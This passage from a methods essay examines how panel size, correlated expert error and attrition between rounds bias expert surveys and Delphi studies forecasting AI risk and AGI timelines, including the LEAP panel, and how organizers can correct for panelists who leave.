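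We cannot tell from this split how much error the experts share. If their stated ranges matched the true size of their errors, the near equality of the two parts would imply almost no correlation. But if the correlation is 0.39, as in Cooke's panels, the 51 units of variance from disagreement must equal 0.61σ². That makes σ² about 84, compared with the 49 units implied by the experts' ranges, so their typical errors would be about 1.3 times as large as those ranges imply. We need the outcomes to tell whether the experts are independent and well calibrated, or correlated and overconfident.

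### Reasons to recruit a large panel anyway

Effective panel size matters when organizers want an accurate estimate of the risk. If they want to report what experts believe, shared mistakes are part of what they are measuring, and a larger random sample measures those beliefs better.

Large panels are especially useful for comparing groups of experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the Longitudinal Panel's second survey, covers 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. If about 40% of both computer scientists and industry professionals held some view, the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. With ten people in each group, the margin would be 43 points, and almost any real difference could be mistaken for chance.

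Recruiting many people from the same workplaces reduces this benefit, and the same formula shows by how much. On the Longitudinal Panel, 75 of the policy experts came from 17 organizations, an average of 4.4 from each. If colleagues' opinions have a correlation of 0.2, those 75 people's answers estimate their profession's views about as precisely as answers from 45 people at separate organizations would.

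A study that surveys the same people repeatedly also needs spare members, because some will leave.

Legitimacy is another reason to recruit a large panel. Critics can easily dismiss ten experts as the organizers' friends, but several hundred experts from many institutions are harder to dismiss, even if they are hardly more accurate. The workshop participants described by Jackson and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in the design of oversight bodies. A small specialist group may work better but struggle to win trust. Broad participation can make a body's conclusions more acceptable, but it also makes consensus harder to reach and gives interested parties more opportunities to apply pressure. An anonymous survey largely avoids these problems, since hundreds of people can answer without having to agree.

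## Panelists who leave between rounds

If panelists leave at random between rounds, the panel's results only become less precise. But if sceptics leave more often than worried panelists, the panel's risk estimate rises even though nobody has become more worried.

### How leaving can look like a change of mind

Suppose half of a panel of 100 puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the other half puts it at 1%. Before the second round, 10% of the worried half and 30% of the sceptical half leave. The remaining 45 worried panelists and 35 sceptics all repeat their first answers.

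| Way of combining answers | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.5% | 11.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Median | 10.5% | 20% |

The median moves most because the worried panelists are now in the majority. For the mean, a simple formula gives the size of the shift:

shift from leaving = share who leave × (stayers' first-round mean − leavers' first-round mean)

In the example, a fifth of the panel left. The stayers' first answers averaged 11.7% and the leavers' averaged 5.75%, so the shift is 0.2 × 5.9, or about 1.2 percentage points. The formula for nonresponse bias has the same form, but people who never reply to an invitation give no answers, whereas leavers have given at least one. Organizers can therefore calculate this shift exactly, though not how the leavers would have answered later.

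Attrition can also create false agreement. If 70% of panelists support a statement, and 10% of its supporters and 30% of its opponents leave, support rises to 75%. In a study that defines consensus as 75% agreement, the panel would reach consensus without anyone changing their mind.

### How many people AI panels lose

Delphi studies vary widely in how many panelists they lose. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing what clinical trials should measure, describes one study with fewer than ten participants that lost nobody. A much larger one, on oesophageal cancer surgery, lost 15% of its professionals and 17% of its patients between the first two rounds. If a fifth of a panel leaves, and their first answers averaged 5 percentage points below those of the panelists who stayed, their departure alone raises the mean by 1 point.

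The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also lost participants over the months it ran. In a tournament built around debate, each departure removes a source of arguments as well as a forecast.

Murphy and colleagues report that expert completions in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) fell by 23% from the first wave to the second and by 4% from the second to the third. These figures probably describe the whole panel, including the public. LEAP had 277 experts in the second wave, so a 23% fall would imply about 360 in the first, but only 339 experts completed any of the first three waves. On these counts, expert completions fell by at most about 18% between the first two waves.

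The losses between the second and third waves differed by group.

| Group | Number in second wave | Loss by third wave |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 60 | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters | 58 | 3.5% |
| Public | 1,022 | 3.8% |
| Computer scientists | 63 | 4.7% |
| Industry staff | 57 | 5.3% |
| Policy experts | 97 | 7.2% |

The average loss, weighted by group size, is 4% for everyone and 5% for the experts alone. This also suggests that the published totals include the public.

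The economists lost about one person and the policy experts about seven, so the professions differ by only a few people. But at these rates, 83% of the economists and only 44% of the policy experts would remain after 12 monthly waves.

The panel has kept more of its members than that. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave and the eighth, which ran in April and May 2026. At most 399 people completed the first wave, so at least 66% of them were still answering about nine months later. The institute's summaries of the next two waves, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), do not give the number of completions.

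### Who leaves, and why

In 1984, M. J. Bardecki reported that panelists whose views lay far from the group's were more likely to drop out of a Delphi study. This is plausible, because a panelist who learns in every round that most colleagues disagree may see little point in continuing. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* warns that such departures can make a panel's final agreement look stronger than it was.

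The evidence since then is thin. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a review of published studies, found that most did not discuss why panelists had left. Dissent is only one possible reason. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned* suggests that those who leave may instead be busier or less interested in the topic.

Panelists who leave usually cite lack of time when organizers ask why. *Understanding occupational safety and health surveillance* describes a panel of ten experts, with eight taking part in the second round and seven in the third. Those who dropped out mainly blamed conflicting commitments. This group is too small to prove much, and "too busy" can also be a polite way of saying that the exercise seemed pointless.

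A small study of attitudes to AI shows how a few departures can complicate a finding. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) interviewed museum professionals in four waves, and the number of participants fell from 23 to 19. Both collection researchers left before the 2025 wave, and one had strongly resisted the use of AI. Resistance seemed to soften in later waves, but the study acknowledges that these departures may have contributed.

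Comparing the first-round estimates of panelists who left an AI risk study with those of panelists who stayed would directly test whether the two groups differed. Saeri and colleagues have made the data from the 2025 Delphi study public, so other researchers could try this if the files link each anonymous panelist's answers across rounds.

Panelists can drop out because they change jobs, rather than from boredom or dissent. NIMLAS's *Attrition Research Review* (2026) distinguishes between failing to locate panel members, failing to contact them and failing to get their cooperation. A researcher who changes employer may lose the email address that the organizers use. One who joins a frontier lab that forbids outside surveys has to leave the panel even if they want to continue.

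Panelists who leave to join AI labs could bias a panel in the opposite direction from sceptics who drop out. If labs mostly hire people who expect rapid progress, these departures remove early forecasts and make the panel's expected date for AGI later. The two kinds of attrition could partly cancel out, so the average could stay stable even though the membership has changed a lot.

Some people stay on a panel but stop answering the questions they know most about. Murphy and colleagues mention that several members of the Longitudinal Panel skip questions because they have inside information. Counts of completed surveys don't show this loss, so organizers should also publish the number of answers to each question.

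### Did the 2026 timelines update compare the same people?

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* did compare the same people across waves, but on a question about AI's impact rather than timelines. The panel rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium such as agriculture. The table gives the average expected level among people who completed both waves.

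| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Departures cannot have produced these increases, because each group's two averages come from the same people. Those who left might have changed their ratings differently, though. If a third of the original experts had left, their ratings would have had to fall by about 0.4 on average to cancel out the rise among those who stayed, and nothing suggests that they would have.

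In the same comparison, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. The small average rise was therefore the net result of larger changes in both directions.

Taking part may have changed some people's views, an effect called panel conditioning. The museum study raises the possibility that its yearly interviews led participants to pay more attention to AI. Members of the Longitudinal Panel think about AI's future every month, so their views could drift away from those of colleagues who do not. Comparing only people who completed both waves can't correct for this.

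The institute gives no earlier answers to its question about the date of AGI. The experts' median of 2050 is therefore a baseline for later waves and does not show that anyone changed their estimate.

Attrition could affect whether that forecast comes true, since AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panel agrees that it exists. Suppose 45% of panelists believe this and 55% do not. If 10% of the believers and 30% of the doubters then leave, the believers become a 51% majority, and AGI would count as having arrived without any change in technology or opinion. The institute could prevent this by weighting the vote to match the original panel.

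### Surveys that draw new respondents each time

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI avoids attrition by inviting a new group of authors each time. Its pooled forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2061 to 2047 between the 2016 and 2023 surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or continuing an old habit of placing AGI about 15 to 25 years away. Habit alone is a poor explanation, because the 2016 survey's date was 45 years away.

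Different people answering could also explain the change. The field grew quickly between the surveys, and people who joined it after recent breakthroughs may have expected faster progress from the start. However, almost all of the change came between the 2022 survey, which gave 2060, and the 2023 one. The profession could not have changed that much in a year, and Grace and colleagues found that adding four venues in 2023 made little difference. Many researchers therefore probably changed their minds, although we cannot tell from the survey which ones.

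Some earlier studies combined the two designs. Murphy and colleagues note that two surveys published in 2022 matched some respondents to their own 2016 answers. This gives a small panel within a larger survey, but only of people willing to reply twice.

Asking the same people twice also measures change more precisely. If *n* people answer each time, individual answers have variance σ², and the correlation between a person's two answers is *c*, then:

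variance of the average change = 2σ²(1 − *c*)/*n*

With two separate random samples, *c* is zero. If *c* is 0.8, surveying the same 264 people twice measures the change as precisely as surveying two fresh samples of 1,320 people each. But the repeat survey measures change only among the kind of people who stay, whereas a fresh sample also includes newcomers to the field. A study meant to track both the profession and its members' changes of mind needs both returning panelists and fresh samples.

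### Keeping panelists and correcting for those who leave

The Longitudinal Panel pays experts $2,000 for a full year of 12 surveys. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, which works out to about $227 an hour. Superforecasters get half as much per survey and spend about twice as long, so they earn about $56 an hour before any prizes for accuracy. They were still no more likely than the experts to leave between the second and third waves, so pay is evidently not the only reason people stay.

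The timing of payment can also affect whether panelists stay. The Longitudinal Panel pays for each completed survey, so members lose little by stopping. The Social Science Prediction Platform offers $200 for the first six months only to panelists who complete 80% of the projects (*About the Forecasting Panel*). This gives them a reason to continue, but those who fall too far behind lose that reason, and others may rush their answers to qualify.

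Crediting panelists costs organizers less than paying them. Saeri and colleagues named many of their panelists as co-authors, which is probably worth more to an academic than to an engineer at a lab. Some studies name only the panelists who finished, which gives people a stronger reason to stay.

Shorter rounds address the most common complaint. *Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation*, a plan for a medical Delphi study, calls for 30 to 45 minutes of each panelist's time per round, reminders after 7 and 12 days, and the removal of items from later rounds once the panel has agreed on them. But panelists can't reconsider an item after it is removed, which is a drawback in AI, where a new model can change people's views within weeks.

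Organizers can also fill in each panelist's previous answers and ask only for changes. This saves time, but a tired panelist may leave an outdated number in place, making opinion look more stable than it is. Organizers could measure this effect by giving a random half of the panel a blank form.

Some organizers reduce attrition after the first round by sending a preliminary invitation and admitting only people who reply to it. But those who would have left may then never join, which replaces attrition with nonresponse. The organizers also lose the first-round answers that would have shown how these people differed from those who stayed.

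A refreshment sample replaces panelists who leave with new people. It keeps the panel large and brings in recent entrants to the field, but it makes changes in the panel's estimates between rounds harder to interpret unless organizers report newcomers separately at first. If newcomers from the same sampling frame answer differently from existing members, either attrition or panel conditioning may be distorting the results. Newcomers are harder to add to a Delphi study because they have missed the earlier exchange of reasons.

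Organizers can correct much of the bias caused by departures if they weight each remaining panelist by one divided by the probability that this kind of panelist would stay. They first have to estimate that probability, as Kolenikov, Dutwin and colleagues (2022) set out to do for a large American survey panel in *Predicting Future Participation in AmeriSpeak Panel*. In the example at the start of this section, the worried panelists get a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11, and the sceptics get 1/0.7, or 1.43. Each group again has half of the total weight, and the mean returns to 10.5%.

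Reweighting the remaining panelists to account for those who left works better than reweighting for initial nonresponse because organizers can use people's first risk estimates as well as their age or job. It still assumes that the sceptics who left would have answered later rounds like the sceptics who stayed. If the most stubborn sceptics left, the weighted result will exaggerate how much the panel changed its mind.

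Economists have a more elaborate method for forecasters who come and go. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) treats a missing inflation forecast as an unknown number to estimate, instead of dropping the forecaster. It finds that how analysts handle entries, exits and gaps can materially affect results, though simple averaging may be adequate when few people come and go. The method would be harder to apply to AI catastrophe, because analysts have no series of past outcomes to show how each panelist's forecasts relate to events.

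The simplest safeguard is to publish three figures for every repeated question: everyone's first answer, the stayers' first answer and the stayers' latest answer. In the example, the means would be 10.5%, 11.7% and 11.7%. The difference between the first two is the effect of panelists leaving, and the difference between the last two is the change among those who stayed, which is zero here.
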